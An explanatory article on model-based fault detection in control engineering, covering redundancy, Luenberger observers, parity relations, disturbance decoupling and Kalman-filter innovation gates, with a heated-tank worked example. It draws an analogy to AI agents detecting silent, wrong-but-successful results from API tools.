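# Model-based fault detection and its use for checking the tool results of AI agents

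## Sensors, tools and the idea of checking a reading against a model

Model-based fault detection is a control engineering method for detecting when part of a machine has gone wrong. A computer uses a model of the machine and other measurements to predict what a sensor should read, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. Research began in the early 1970s, with aerospace and chemical plants among the first uses, and carmakers now build the method into ordinary engines. AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, have a related weakness because a tool can return a wrong answer that looks just like a right one.

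*Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines* (Merrill, 1988) describes trials in which engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center fed artificial sensor faults into the control system of a full-scale F100 jet engine. About 13 seconds into a trial meant for a pressure sensor, the detection program raised an alarm about a different sensor, which measured the gas temperature at the fan turbine inlet. The engineers had not planned this fault. They suspected an amplifier in the temperature circuit but could not prove it because the fault did not repeat. They replaced the amplifier and did not see the fault again. The program could raise the alarm because it used a model of the engine and readings from other sensors to estimate what the temperature should have been.

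In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent a few nearly identical queries to a commercial people-search API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). They searched for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the range written as "51,200", the format the vendor expects, the service found 28,417 records. With a hyphen instead of the comma, it found 160,884, the same number as when the query left out company size, because the server had ignored the malformed range. Every response had HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and no error message. An agent that wrote the hyphen would receive a count more than five times the correct one, with no indication in the response that it was wrong.

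### Terms from control engineering and from AI agents

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the system they monitor, whether it is a factory or a single engine. Its inputs are commands from a controller, such as a target fuel flow, which actuators carry out. Its outputs are the quantities that sensors measure. Disturbances, such as gusts of wind, also affect the plant, but nobody controls them or knows them directly. In their university textbook *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, Nyberg and Frisk (2020) sort faults by whether they arise in an actuator, the process itself or a sensor.

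A fault is an unwanted deviation of a component from its normal behaviour. Nyberg and Frisk reserve "failure" for a fault that permanently stops the system from doing its job. Merrill and other earlier writers use "failure" for both, as do several recent papers on AI tools.

A model, in this field, is any description that lets a computer work out which output should follow from the known inputs and the other measurements. It may be a set of differential equations, but a lookup table or a list of logical rules will also do. The residual is what remains after the comparison, and in the simplest case

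residual = reading minus expected reading.

Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, require the residual to stay near zero under any disturbance while the plant is healthy, and to move when a fault occurs. Measurements contain noise and models contain errors, so a healthy plant's residual is seldom exactly zero. Engineers therefore set a threshold and raise an alarm only when the residual exceeds it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed faults but increases false alarms.

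An AI agent works in a loop in which a language model writes a tool call, such as an API request, and reads the result before deciding on the next step. The harness is the program around the model that runs these calls and returns the results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies results that carry a success status but do not answer the request. In its leading example, an agent asks a catalog how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name, so the API ignores that filter and counts all the samples that meet the other condition. A silent tool fault is a result of this kind, which is wrong but well formed and comes with no error message. Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research APIs and found at least one such fault in 11 of them. Agents usually miss these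 faults.

A tool corresponds to a sensor and its result to a reading, and the harness is the natural place for a check. Dip and colleagues and Li and colleagues trace their own checks to software testing rather than control engineering, so the comparison with sensors is an analogy they do not propose. It is also imperfect. A broken thermometer misreports the right quantity, whereas the people-search service probably counted correctly but for a different query, because part of the command never took effect. In a plant, that would be closer to an actuator fault. The distinction does not help the agent, which receives only a number that does not match its request.

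### Three kinds of redundancy

Engineers get an expected reading from redundancy, which means having more than one way to learn the same quantity. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984) say in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* that all failure detection methods depend on redundancy. Merrill divides the redundancy available for sensors into three kinds.

Direct redundancy, also called hardware redundancy, means measuring the same variable with several sensors, usually with a vote among them. Any detectable disagreement between two like sensors indicates a fault, so the method catches both what Merrill calls hard failures (a reading out of range, or far off within it) and soft ones (a small offset or a slow drift). Identifying which sensor is wrong requires a third, and Nyberg and Frisk describe triple sensors as common practice in safety-critical components.

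Duplicate hardware costs money, adds weight and takes up space. Merrill also says that it makes engine control systems less reliable than the analytical alternatives do, whereas Nyberg and Frisk call it a highly reliable way to detect faults. Both claims can be true. Comparing two real sensors is a dependable test, but every added sensor is another part that can break and has to be monitored.

Analytical redundancy replaces the second sensor with a calculation. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of a production car engine with sensors for intake air flow, inlet manifold pressure and engine speed. Pressure and speed together determine how much air the cylinders draw, so a stored table can turn those two readings into an estimate of the air flow. If the measured air flow differs substantially from the estimate, something is wrong. Designers can also make such a scheme especially sensitive to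 one type of fault, such as slow drift. A table is not enough when the plant changes over time, and the next section explains how engineers compute residuals in that case.

Model-based fault detection adds no hardware to each car or engine, but it shifts the cost to development. According to Nyberg and Frisk, most of the design work is likely to go into the model, and the model's accuracy usually limits how well the whole system performs. Diagnosis needs a better model than control does. A controller's feedback compensates for moderate errors in its model, but a diagnosis system has no such correction, so a model error can look like a fault in the plant. A calculated value also can't always replace a sensor. In the inner control loop of an aircraft, for example, the system must switch immediately to another physical sensor when one is faulty.

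Merrill's remaining kind, temporal redundancy, needs only one sensor and compares its successive samples. A range check asks whether the value is physically reasonable, and a rate check asks whether it has changed faster than the real quantity could. These checks are simple and reliable, but they catch only hard failures. A thermometer that drifts by a small amount every hour passes both. (Nyberg and Frisk use the term "temporal redundancy" differently, for model equations that link past inputs and outputs, so the word needs some care from one text to the next.)

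In practice, duplicate sensors and computed estimates work together. According to Merrill, the control system of the PW2037 airliner engine had two sensors and a computed estimate for each measurement. It compared the two sensors with each other and, if they disagreed, used the estimate to decide which one to drop. The engine then ran on the remaining sensor. The estimate also allowed the engine to keep running after both sensors had failed.

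Simple checks catch fewer kinds of fault in tools than in sensors. Error codes, timeouts and malformed data are roughly equivalent to an out-of-range reading from an engine sensor, and a harness catches them easily. A count of 160,884 is badly wrong but possible. A sensor sampled many times a second would show an error of that size as a sudden jump, whereas an agent may call a tool once and have no earlier result to compare. Calling the tool again is a poor substitute for a second sensor, because the same fault can recur. The server that discarded the badly written range would presumably discard it again, and in the main benchmark that Dip and colleagues built, every call returns the same wrong number. In the faults they study, the response is also internally consistent, so evidence of the error has to come from outside it.

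### Detection, isolation, estimation and accommodation

Raising an alarm is the first step in fault diagnosis, which Sheikhi and colleagues divide into four problems of roughly increasing difficulty.

Detection means deciding that a fault is present and, usually, when it began. Isolation means working out which component is faulty. In the car engine, a mismatch in the air flow could come from any of the three sensors or from a leak between the air-flow sensor and the cylinders, and one residual cannot separate these cases. To isolate the fault, engineers need several residuals that respond to different faults, or some knowledge of what each fault looks like.

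Estimation goes further by measuring how large the fault is and how it develops. Nyberg and Frisk call this step identification. It matters when the response depends on the fault's size or growth. For example, operators may tolerate a slight offset until the next service but not a growing one.

Accommodation, which Sheikhi and colleagues call mitigation, means continuing to operate despite the fault, usually by replacing the bad reading with an estimate. Merrill credits the first use of analytical redundancy on engine sensors to Wallhagen and Arpasi in 1974, and their work was mostly about this step. They used a small turbojet with two sensors, one for rotor speed and one for compressor pressure, and checked each sensor's rate of change separately. Four impossible rates in a row counted as a failure, and because each check covered only one sensor, a failed check also identified the faulty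 sensor. The computer then replaced the lost reading with a value from a table. The engine still reached 92 percent of its maximum thrust with one sensor gone and 87 percent with both gone, although the engineers had to lengthen the acceleration time from 3 seconds to 30.

An agent with a suspect count has the same jobs, but it may not need to do all of them. If it can discard the count and use another tool, it has little need to know how large the error was. It does need to know whether the tool, the documentation or its own request was at fault, because that determines whether trying again is worthwhile.

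### How the field began

Beard's MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), is an early statement of the move from spare parts to calculation. It begins with the drawbacks of standby redundancy, in which a spare takes over when the main component fails. A spare is simple to design, but it contributes nothing while it waits, and the system still has to detect the failure in time to switch to it.

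Beard preferred components that can substitute for one another. For example, three gyroscopes at right angles measure a spacecraft's full rotation. If a fourth is mounted at a slant, so that it picks up part of the rotation about every axis, the full measurement is still available when any one of the others fails. A fourth mounted parallel to one of them could replace only that one. The slanted arrangement makes data processing harder, and Beard counted on the rapid growth of special-purpose computers to handle it. To find the failed component, he designed "detection filters", which use the system's measurements to produce error signals that indicate where the failure is.

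Alan Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1976), first issued as a NASA report in November 1975, covers methods ranging from filters built to react to particular failures to statistical tests on the prediction errors of ordinary filters, and weighs each method's complexity against its performance. Chow and Willsky's *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984) splits the process into two stages, generating a residual and making a decision based on it. It argues that robustness against an imperfect model should come from the first stage. If the residual reacts to every small modelling error, it is hard to tell failures from modelling errors in the decision stage.

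By 1990 the field had expanded beyond mathematical models to include methods based on rules and expert knowledge, and *Fault diagnosis in dynamic systems using analytical and knowledge-based redundancy* (Frank, 1990) surveyed both. The rule- and knowledge-based methods are relevant to software tools such as a people-search service, for which we have no differential equations.

### What would have to carry over

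The question for AI agents is what would serve as the model, the residual and the threshold when the reading is a tool's output.

To get a model to check a result against, an agent could predict the result before reading it. It could also use the API's documentation, which sets some limits on what a correct result can be, or relations between results. Li and colleagues used one such relation when they compared the count with a filter to the count without it. Sending extra queries for this purpose resembles what control engineers call active diagnosis, in which they deliberately excite the plant to reveal a hidden fault.

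When a tool returns a count, the residual is easy to compute by subtracting the expected count from the returned one. There is no obvious way to subtract one page of text or list of search hits from another, so these results need some other measure of surprise.

Checks on software readings still need thresholds. In one test by Li and colleagues, the same query returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042. A check for exact equality would have raised a false alarm, so they repeated the base query for each service and set the tolerance from the difference between the results.

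## Computing a residual with an observer or a parity relation

The car engine's lookup table works because the air flow depends only on conditions at that moment. Many measured quantities also depend on what happened earlier. The temperature of a water tank, for example, depends on how long the heater has been running, so a computer that predicts the thermometer's reading has to keep track of the tank's past. Engineers usually do this with a state-space model:

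x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + f(t)

Here t counts time steps. The state x is a list of numbers that summarizes everything in the plant's past that still affects its future. The inputs u are the known commands, and the outputs y are the sensor readings. The matrix A determines how the state carries over from one step to the next, B determines how the inputs change it, and C determines which combination of state variables each sensor measures. The last term, f, is a sensor fault and equals zero while the sensors work correctly. Real sensors also add random noise, which the next section covers.

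A heated tank needs only one state variable:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x(t) + f(t)

Let x be how many degrees warmer the water is than the room. Each minute the water loses a tenth of that difference, and the heater adds u degrees. With u fixed at 2, the water settles at 20 degrees above the room, because it then loses the same 2 degrees each minute that the heater adds. Chow's MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), uses an equation of the same form for a vehicle, with velocity in place of temperature and a coefficient below one to represent friction and drag.

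Suppose from some minute onward the thermometer reads 1 degree too high, so f = 1. The reading changes from 20 to 21. Both values are reasonable for a heated tank, so a range check would pass them.

### Running the model beside the plant

The simplest way to get an expected reading is to feed the heater commands to a copy of the model and let it run. Writing x̂ for the computed temperature,

x̂(t+1) = 0.9x̂(t) + u(t)

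r(t) = y(t) − x̂(t)

where r is the residual. If x̂ starts at the right value, the residual is zero until the fault occurs and then stays at 1 for as long as the bias lasts, which is ideal.

In practice x̂ drifts away from the true temperature. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtracting the model's equation from the tank's gives e(t+1) = 0.9e(t), so an initial error of 10 degrees is still about 1 degree after 22 minutes. Żak (2010) calls this an open-loop observer and judges it impractical in *Observers for LTI Systems*, lecture notes from Purdue University. The designer cannot speed up the decay because it depends only on A, and in an unstable plant the error grows.

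A model error does more harm than a bad starting value because it adds to e at every step. If sunlight warms the tank by 0.1 degrees a minute and the model omits this heating, the error becomes 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and approaches 1 degree. At that point a working thermometer produces the same residual as a faulty one. In a perfectly insulated tank, where the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.9, the error would grow without limit.

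### The Luenberger observer

David Luenberger's papers of 1966 and 1971 developed the standard remedy, which is to correct the estimate with each measurement:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂(t))

The term in brackets is the residual. The gain L, which the designer chooses, sets how much of the residual goes back into the estimate. Subtracting this equation from the plant's, and using y = Cx + f, gives

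e(t+1) = (A − LC)e(t) − Lf(t)

r(t) = Ce(t) + f(t)

The matrix A − LC now determines how quickly errors die out. A plant is observable if its inputs and outputs over a stretch of time are enough to work out its state. Żak shows that for an observable plant, the designer can choose the eigenvalues of A − LC, and so the speed of decay, freely, except that complex eigenvalues must come in conjugate pairs. In the tank, L = 0.4 gives a factor of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. An initial error of 10 degrees falls below 1 degree in four minutes, and the error from the sunlight levels off at 0.2 degrees.

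The term −Lf(t) appears because the observer also corrects its estimate towards false readings. When the 1-degree bias begins, the estimate is still right and the residual is 1. The observer then adds 0.4 times that residual to its estimate, which becomes 0.4 degrees too high, and the residual falls to 0.6. Over the next two minutes the residual falls to 0.4 and then 0.3, and it eventually settles at 0.2, when the estimate is 0.8 degrees too high. At that point, the correction adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 degrees a minute and the simulated tank loses a tenth of the 0.8-degree excess, also 0.08 degrees, so the residual stays at 0.2.

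Nyberg and Frisk show that such feedback generally does not eventually force the residual to zero, because a constant sensor fault keeps pushing the estimation error away from zero. In the tank, a fifth of the fault remains in the residual, and the observer absorbs the rest.

The residuals for three values of the gain L show how L affects the residual's response to a thermometer bias of 1 degree and to unmodelled sunlight that adds 0.1 degrees a minute, each starting at minute 0.

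| Cause | Gain L | Minute 0 | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor bias | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor bias | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sensor bias | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sunlight | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sunlight | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Sunlight | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the long run, the two causes give the same residual whatever the gain. For a constant bias f and a constant unmodelled input w, the residual settles at (0.1f + w)/(0.1 + L), so a larger L shrinks both contributions in the same proportion. The causes can be distinguished only in the first few minutes, when the bias makes the residual jump and the sunlight makes it rise gradually. A designer who uses a high-gain observer to detect this bias therefore has to detect it during those minutes.

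For an observer that serves a controller, Żak cites a textbook recommendation to make the observer's error decay two to six times faster than the controller's own response, so that the controller soon works with good estimates. A fast observer's estimates also quickly follow a faulty sensor's readings, which is a drawback for fault detection.

### Parity relations

The state can also be eliminated altogether. In a healthy tank y(t) equals x(t), so the readings themselves must satisfy the tank's equation, and

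p(t+1) = y(t+1) − 0.9y(t) − u(t)

must be zero. This is a parity relation, and p is its residual. At 20 degrees with a healthy sensor, p = 20 − 18 − 2 = 0. When the bias begins, p = 21 − 18 − 2 = 1. One minute later both readings contain the bias, and p = 21 − 18.9 − 2 = 0.1, where it stays.

For larger plants there is a general recipe, which Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, set out in its current form. The designer stacks s successive outputs into one column Y and the matching inputs into a column U. Repeated use of the state-space equations then gives, for a healthy plant,

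Y = Ox + TU

where x is the state at the start of the window, O stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on, and T collects the effects of the inputs. The state is unknown, so the designer looks for a row of numbers P with PO = 0. Multiplying by P removes the state, and P(Y − TU) is a residual that uses only known quantities. For the tank with s = 2, O is the column (1, 0.9) and P is the row (−0.9, 1), which gives the relation above. With m sensors and n state variables, a window of s samples yields at least sm − n independent relations, and exactly that many when the window is long enough for an observable plant.

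Potter and Suman studied only relations between readings taken at the same instant. For example, when four accelerometers measure motion in three dimensions, some fixed combination of their readings must always be zero. Engineers on an aircraft sensor project had already compared readings from different times, and in his thesis Chow extended Potter and Suman's framework to cover such relations in general. He also showed that every sensor has its own parity relation, which reaches back at most as many time steps as there are state variables. Engineers can therefore test a sensor against its own past readings if they know the actuators are working.

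Chow compared different ways of forming a residual from one relation between a vehicle's velocity v and acceleration a, v(k+1) = v(k) + Ta(k), where T is the length of a time step. Suppose the velocity sensor develops a constant bias. If the computer evaluates the relation directly, the residual shows the bias for only one step, because after that both velocity readings contain the bias and it cancels. If the computer instead takes one velocity reading at the start and predicts all later ones from the accelerometer, the bias remains visible, but accelerometer noise builds up in the prediction. Chow considered this acceptable when the noise is low or the monitoring period is short, or if the computer restarts the prediction at intervals. Feeding part of the residual back into the prediction, as an observer does, keeps the noise from building up.

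### How observers and parity relations are connected

Setting L = 0.9 in the tank's observer makes A − LC zero, so that any estimation error disappears after one step. Engineers call this a deadbeat observer. Its equation becomes

x̂(t+1) = 0.9x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.9(y(t) − x̂(t)) = 0.9y(t) + u(t)

The old estimate no longer appears, and the residual y(t+1) − x̂(t+1) is the parity relation. Patton and Chen (1991), in *Robust Fault Detection Using Eigenstructure Assignment*, proved a more general version of this equivalence for observers whose residuals are also unaffected by disturbances.

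For other gains, a little algebra gives

r(t+1) = p(t+1) + (0.9 − L)r(t)

The observer's residual is the parity residual plus a fraction of its own previous value. With L = 0.4 the fraction is 0.5, and the parity values 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 become 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3. With L = 0 the fraction is 0.9 and the residual stays at 1. More generally, Li, Ding and colleagues state that every observer-based residual for a linear plant is one basic residual passed through some stable filter. The choice between an observer and a parity relation therefore depends largely on how much filtering the designer wants. In *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, a survey with applications to aircraft and cars, Isermann (2004) finds that parity equations are simpler to design and implement than observers that estimate outputs, and that the two give approximately the same results.

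In continuous time, a filter of sufficiently high order also lets the computer obtain the residual without differentiating any measurement. This is useful because a continuous-time parity relation contains derivatives instead of successive samples, and Nyberg and Frisk note that noise makes these hard to compute reliably, especially second or third derivatives. The filter also smooths out noise, although heavier smoothing delays the response to a fault.

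### Removing the effect of disturbances

Sunlight on the tank is a disturbance, and no choice of gain removed it. Disturbance decoupling means designing a residual that does not respond to a disturbance at all, however large it is. The designer adds a term to the model,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ed(t)

where d is the unknown disturbance and the matrix E describes which state variables it affects and in what proportion. Patton and Chen assume that E is known even though the values of d are not.

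Consider two tanks standing side by side in the same sunlight. One loses a tenth of its excess temperature each minute and the other a fifth:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + u₁(t) + d(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.8x₂(t) + u₂(t) + d(t)

Each tank's own parity residual now contains d. Subtracting one from the other cancels it:

[y₁(t+1) − 0.9y₁(t) − u₁(t)] − [y₂(t+1) − 0.8y₂(t) − u₂(t)]

This quantity is zero for healthy thermometers in any weather. A 1-degree bias in the first thermometer still makes it 1 at first and then 0.1.

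An observer can achieve the same thing. Sheikhi and colleagues define an unknown input observer as one whose estimation error does not depend on certain inputs that nobody measures. In the two-tank case it is enough to estimate the temperature difference z = x₁ − x₂. The sunlight adds the same amount to both tanks each minute, so d cancels from the equation for z. Sunlight still changes z indirectly, because the warmed tanks lose heat at different rates, but the observer can follow that change through the thermometer readings. One suitable observer is

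ẑ(t+1) = 0.5ẑ(t) + 0.4y₁(t) − 0.3y₂(t) + u₁(t) − u₂(t)

with residual r = y₁ − y₂ − ẑ. While the sensors are healthy, the error z − ẑ halves every minute regardless of d. If the first thermometer develops a bias of 1 degree, the residual again runs 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and settles at 0.2, but sunlight can no longer produce the same values.

This observer estimates only the difference between the two temperatures. An observer that estimates a chosen combination of state variables is called a functional observer. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) derives conditions under which a stable functional observer exists for a linear plant with unknown inputs.

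Decoupling is harder when a disturbance affects readings over several steps. In a numerical example by Patton and Chen, a disturbance changes one measurement twice as much as another, so weights of −1 and 2 cancel its immediate effect. The disturbance also alters the state, which affects later readings, so the observer's gain must keep that effect out of the residual. They found a gain that did this and made the residual a parity relation. When they changed the plant's coefficients, the same approach no longer worked. A different gain still removed the disturbance, but the residual then depended on its own earlier values, so a decoupled observer does not always produce a parity relation.

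A decoupled residual can also measure the fault. In the two-tank example, a constant bias in the first thermometer makes the residual settle at a fifth of the bias, so multiplying the settled value by five gives the bias, provided the fault is a constant bias in that sensor. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) applies this idea to nonlinear plants. It requires the generator's output to converge to the fault's actual value, even from a wrong starting estimate, and to be unaffected by disturbances.

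### Which faults any residual can detect

Subtracting one tank's equation from the other's removes the effect of sunlight, but it would also remove the effect of a fault that warmed both tanks by the same amount. Some faults are impossible to detect with the available measurements, whichever method is used.

Sheikhi and colleagues express this limit using the set of all data that a healthy plant could produce. For the single tank without sunlight, the values y(t), u(t) and y(t+1) are the coordinates of a point in space, and the healthy points form the plane y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + u(t). The parity residual is zero on the plane and nonzero everywhere else. Sheikhi and colleagues call a fault detectable if it always puts the data outside the healthy set.

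No residual can detect a fault that leaves the data inside the set, because a healthy plant could have produced the same outputs from the same inputs. Any calculation that raised an alarm on these data would also raise one on the healthy plant. For instance, suppose the thermometer's error is 1 degree when monitoring starts and shrinks by 10% every minute. The error then follows the same equation as the tank, and the readings match those of a healthy thermometer in water that started 1 degree warmer.

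Unknown disturbances enlarge the healthy set. If the single tank stands in sunlight of unknown and varying strength, any reading is possible at any time, and the plane expands to fill the whole space. The 1-degree bias then produces the same readings as sunlight that adds 1 degree in one minute and 0.1 degrees in each minute afterwards. Ruling out such sunlight as implausible requires an extra assumption, such as a limit on its strength.

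For linear plants there is an algebraic test. Let H be the matrix that multiplies the unknown quantities in the model equations, meaning the states and the disturbances, and let F be the matrix that multiplies the faults. A fault is detectable if

rank [H F] > rank H

where F here contains only the column for that fault. In other words, the fault must affect the equations in a way that no combination of states and disturbances can imitate. Nyberg and Frisk illustrate this with a disturbance that enters two state equations in the proportion 1 to 2. A fault that enters them in the same proportion fails the test. Passing it means that some residual responds to faults in that component, although particular faults, such as the shrinking thermometer error, may still escape.

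Even a detectable fault may be visible only briefly. Nyberg and Frisk call a fault strongly detectable if some residual keeps responding to it when it is constant. The thermometer bias in the leaky tank is barely strongly detectable, since only a tenth of it remains in the parity residual. In a perfectly insulated tank the relation becomes y(t+1) − y(t) − u(t), and a constant bias cancels after one step, as it did in Chow's vehicle. The residual of an observer with L = 0.4 lasts longer but also decays to zero, as 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on. The bias stays visible in the leaky tank because warmer water cools faster, so a reading that is too high doesn't match the rate of cooling. An insulated tank behaves the same way at every temperature, so a constant bias produces no such mismatch.

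A larger example in Nyberg and Frisk's textbook has the same limitation. It uses a linear model of an aircraft's vertical motion, with sensors for altitude, forward speed and pitch angle. They design a residual that ignores faults in the elevator actuator and responds to faults in the three sensors and the other two actuators. But a constant error in the altitude sensor fades from the residual, and they state that no other design could avoid this. In the model, altitude doesn't affect the rest of the aircraft's motion, so an aircraft with a constant altitude sensor error produces the same data as one flying higher or lower.

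### What the model and the sensors must provide

Nyberg and Frisk show that after decoupling, the number of independent residuals equals the number of sensors minus the number of independent disturbances. The single tank has one residual without sunlight and none with unknown sunlight. Two tanks in the same sunlight have one between them. The aircraft example has three sensors, and the designers treat the elevator fault as a disturbance, which leaves two residuals. A plant therefore needs more sensors than unknown disturbances before any check is possible. For their observer, Patton and Chen similarly require the rank of CE to be smaller than the number of sensors, which leaves at least one combination of readings that the disturbance does not immediately affect.

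Adding sensors does not help if the model is wrong. Isermann warns that unknown input observers require precise knowledge of all the model's matrices. Even a small error matters in the tank example. If the true coefficient is 0.88 instead of 0.9, the parity residual shifts by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 when the tank is 20 degrees above room temperature, which is four times the lasting effect of the 1-degree bias.

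Designers can reduce this problem by choosing which relations to use. Chow describes two links between an aircraft's velocity and its acceleration. Aerodynamic forces depend on velocity and cause acceleration, but engineers know this relationship only from experiments, and their model of it can be quite inaccurate. Acceleration is also, by definition, the rate of change of velocity, which holds for every aircraft in all conditions. A residual that relies on the definition is unaffected by errors in the aerodynamic model, so a designer can trust it more, although it checks less of the plant.

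Healthy operating data can also replace equations. Li, Ding and colleagues build on the fundamental lemma, which Willems and colleagues published in 2005. By this lemma, if a linear plant's recorded inputs were varied enough, every possible healthy record of a given length is a weighted sum of stretches of the recorded data. For the tank, two healthy points that do not lie on one line through the origin are enough to fix the plane, so nobody needs to know the coefficient 0.9. A recording made entirely at 20 degrees with the heater at 2 would only repeat one point, which is not enough. Real recordings also contain noise and disturbances, so Li, Ding and colleagues use a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to separate the plant's main behaviour from these smaller effects.

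The idea of a healthy set also applies to plants that are nonlinear or not physical, so it can serve as an analogy for software tools, although Sheikhi and colleagues write only about dynamical systems. An agent that asks a people-search service how many records match a filter usually has one reading and one unknown, the true number of matching records. Any plausible count is in the healthy set, so the agent cannot compute a residual. The count without the filter gives the agent a second reading and narrows the healthy set, because a filter cannot raise a count. If the two counts are equal, they are still in the set, although equal counts would be very unlikely for a filter on company size.

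## Kalman-filter innovations and the gate on a single reading

A real thermometer in the heated tank might read 20.6 degrees one minute and 19.5 the next while the water stays at 20. A residual of 0.6 therefore means little until an engineer knows how large the residuals of a healthy tank usually are. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is an observer that calculates this along with its estimate. It uses a model that includes noise:

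x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

y(t) = Hx(t) + v(t)

The process noise w represents small random disturbances to the plant, and the measurement noise v represents random errors in the sensor. Both average zero, and each value is independent of all the others. Their variances (average squared sizes) are Q and R. The square root of a variance is the standard deviation. H is the sensor matrix, written C in the observer equations.

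In the tank, A = 0.9 and H = 1 as before. Let R = 0.75 and Q = 0.098, with the heater at 2.

### One cycle of the filter

From one minute to the next the filter keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and a variance P, which describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suppose the estimate is 20.0 and P is 0.1875. The cycle begins by predicting both:

x̂ becomes Ax̂ + Bu

P becomes APA′ + Q

The prime marks a transposed matrix. The predicted temperature is 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20.0, and its variance is 0.81 × 0.1875 + 0.098 = 0.25. Heat loss shrinks the old error a little, and the process noise adds new error.

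The predicted reading is Hx̂, also 20.0. When the thermometer delivers its reading y, the filter computes the innovation, which is the difference between the measurement and the prediction made before using it:

ν = y − Hx̂

The innovation contains the error of the prediction, with variance HPH′, and the noise of the new reading, with variance R. The new noise cannot have influenced a prediction made earlier, so the two are independent and their variances add up:

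S = HPH′ + R

For the tank, S = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The filter now tests the reading by dividing the squared innovation by S and comparing the result with a limit, here 6.63. If the reading passes, the filter uses it to correct the estimate and reduce the variance:

K = PH′S⁻¹

x̂ becomes x̂ + Kν

P becomes P − KHP

The gain K is 0.25/1 = 0.25. A reading of 21.5 has an innovation of 1.5 and a score of 2.25, so the filter uses it. The new estimate is 20 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 20.375, and P returns to 0.1875.

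A reading of 23.5 has an innovation of 3.5 and scores 12.25. The filter rejects it and keeps the predicted 20.0, with P still at 0.25. If the filter had used this reading, the estimate would have risen to 20.875 and the next prediction would have been 20.79. A correct reading of 20 would then have produced an innovation of −0.79. Testing each reading before updating keeps a bad one from distorting the checks on later readings.

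Apart from the test, this is a Luenberger observer with L = AK = 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The gain follows from the noise variances rather than from the designer's choice of how fast the errors should decay. A noisier thermometer therefore leads to smaller corrections.

### Why the innovations have a known scale

Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, describes the innovations of a filter with the correct model as a white sequence, meaning that they average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. If positive innovations tended to follow positive ones, raising the prediction slightly after each positive innovation would improve it. A Kalman filter with the right model and variances already makes the best linear prediction from all earlier readings, so its innovations show no such pattern.

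Other residuals lack this property. The tank's parity residual, y(t+1) − 0.9y(t) − u(t), contains the noise of two readings and shares one of those readings with the next residual. A high reading pushes one residual up and the next one down, so neighbouring residuals have a correlation of about −0.46. The parity residual also has a larger variance, 0.098 + 0.75 × 1.81 = 1.46, compared with 1 for the innovation. The same 3.5-degree error is therefore 3.5 standard deviations of the innovation but only 2.9 of the parity residual.

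For a linear plant, P, S and K do not depend on the readings, so the engineer can calculate them in advance. A fault does not change S either. Chow's master's thesis, *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection* (1976), uses the linearity of the plant and filter to split the innovation into the value it would have had without a fault and the fault's contribution. A lasting 1-degree bias in the tank's thermometer adds 1 degree to the first innovation, then 0.78, then 0.62, and eventually 0.31, on top of noise that still has variance 1.

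### The chi-squared gate

The score ν²/S is the normalised innovation squared, or NIS. With several sensors, ν is a column of numbers and the score becomes

NIS = ν′S⁻¹ν

If the noise is Gaussian, the NIS of a healthy plant follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per reading tested. For one reading, 95% of healthy scores fall below 3.84 and 99% below 6.63. For two readings tested together, the 99% limit is 9.21, and for three it is 11.34. The engineer picks a limit, called the gate, and the filter rejects or flags readings whose NIS exceeds it.

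For a single reading, engineers often state the gate in standard deviations of the innovation. The limit on the NIS is then the square of that number.

| Gate (standard deviations) | Limit on NIS | Healthy readings rejected | Wrong rejections at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.63 | 1% | 36 an hour |
| 3 | 9 | 0.27% | about 10 an hour |
| 5 | 25 | 0.00006% | one in about 20 days |

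In a well-tuned filter, 36 wrong rejections an hour do little harm. With each one, the tank's filter skips one update and P rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the next good reading brings it back down. The rejections would be a nuisance if each one set off an alarm for an operator.

A narrow gate still misses small faults. When a 1-degree bias begins, the 99% gate has about a 6% chance of rejecting the reading, and this chance falls as the filter adapts to the bias. Detecting such a fault requires a test that adds up evidence over time. The gate has an 82% chance of rejecting a 3.5-degree error, but misses it when noise pulls the reading back towards the prediction.

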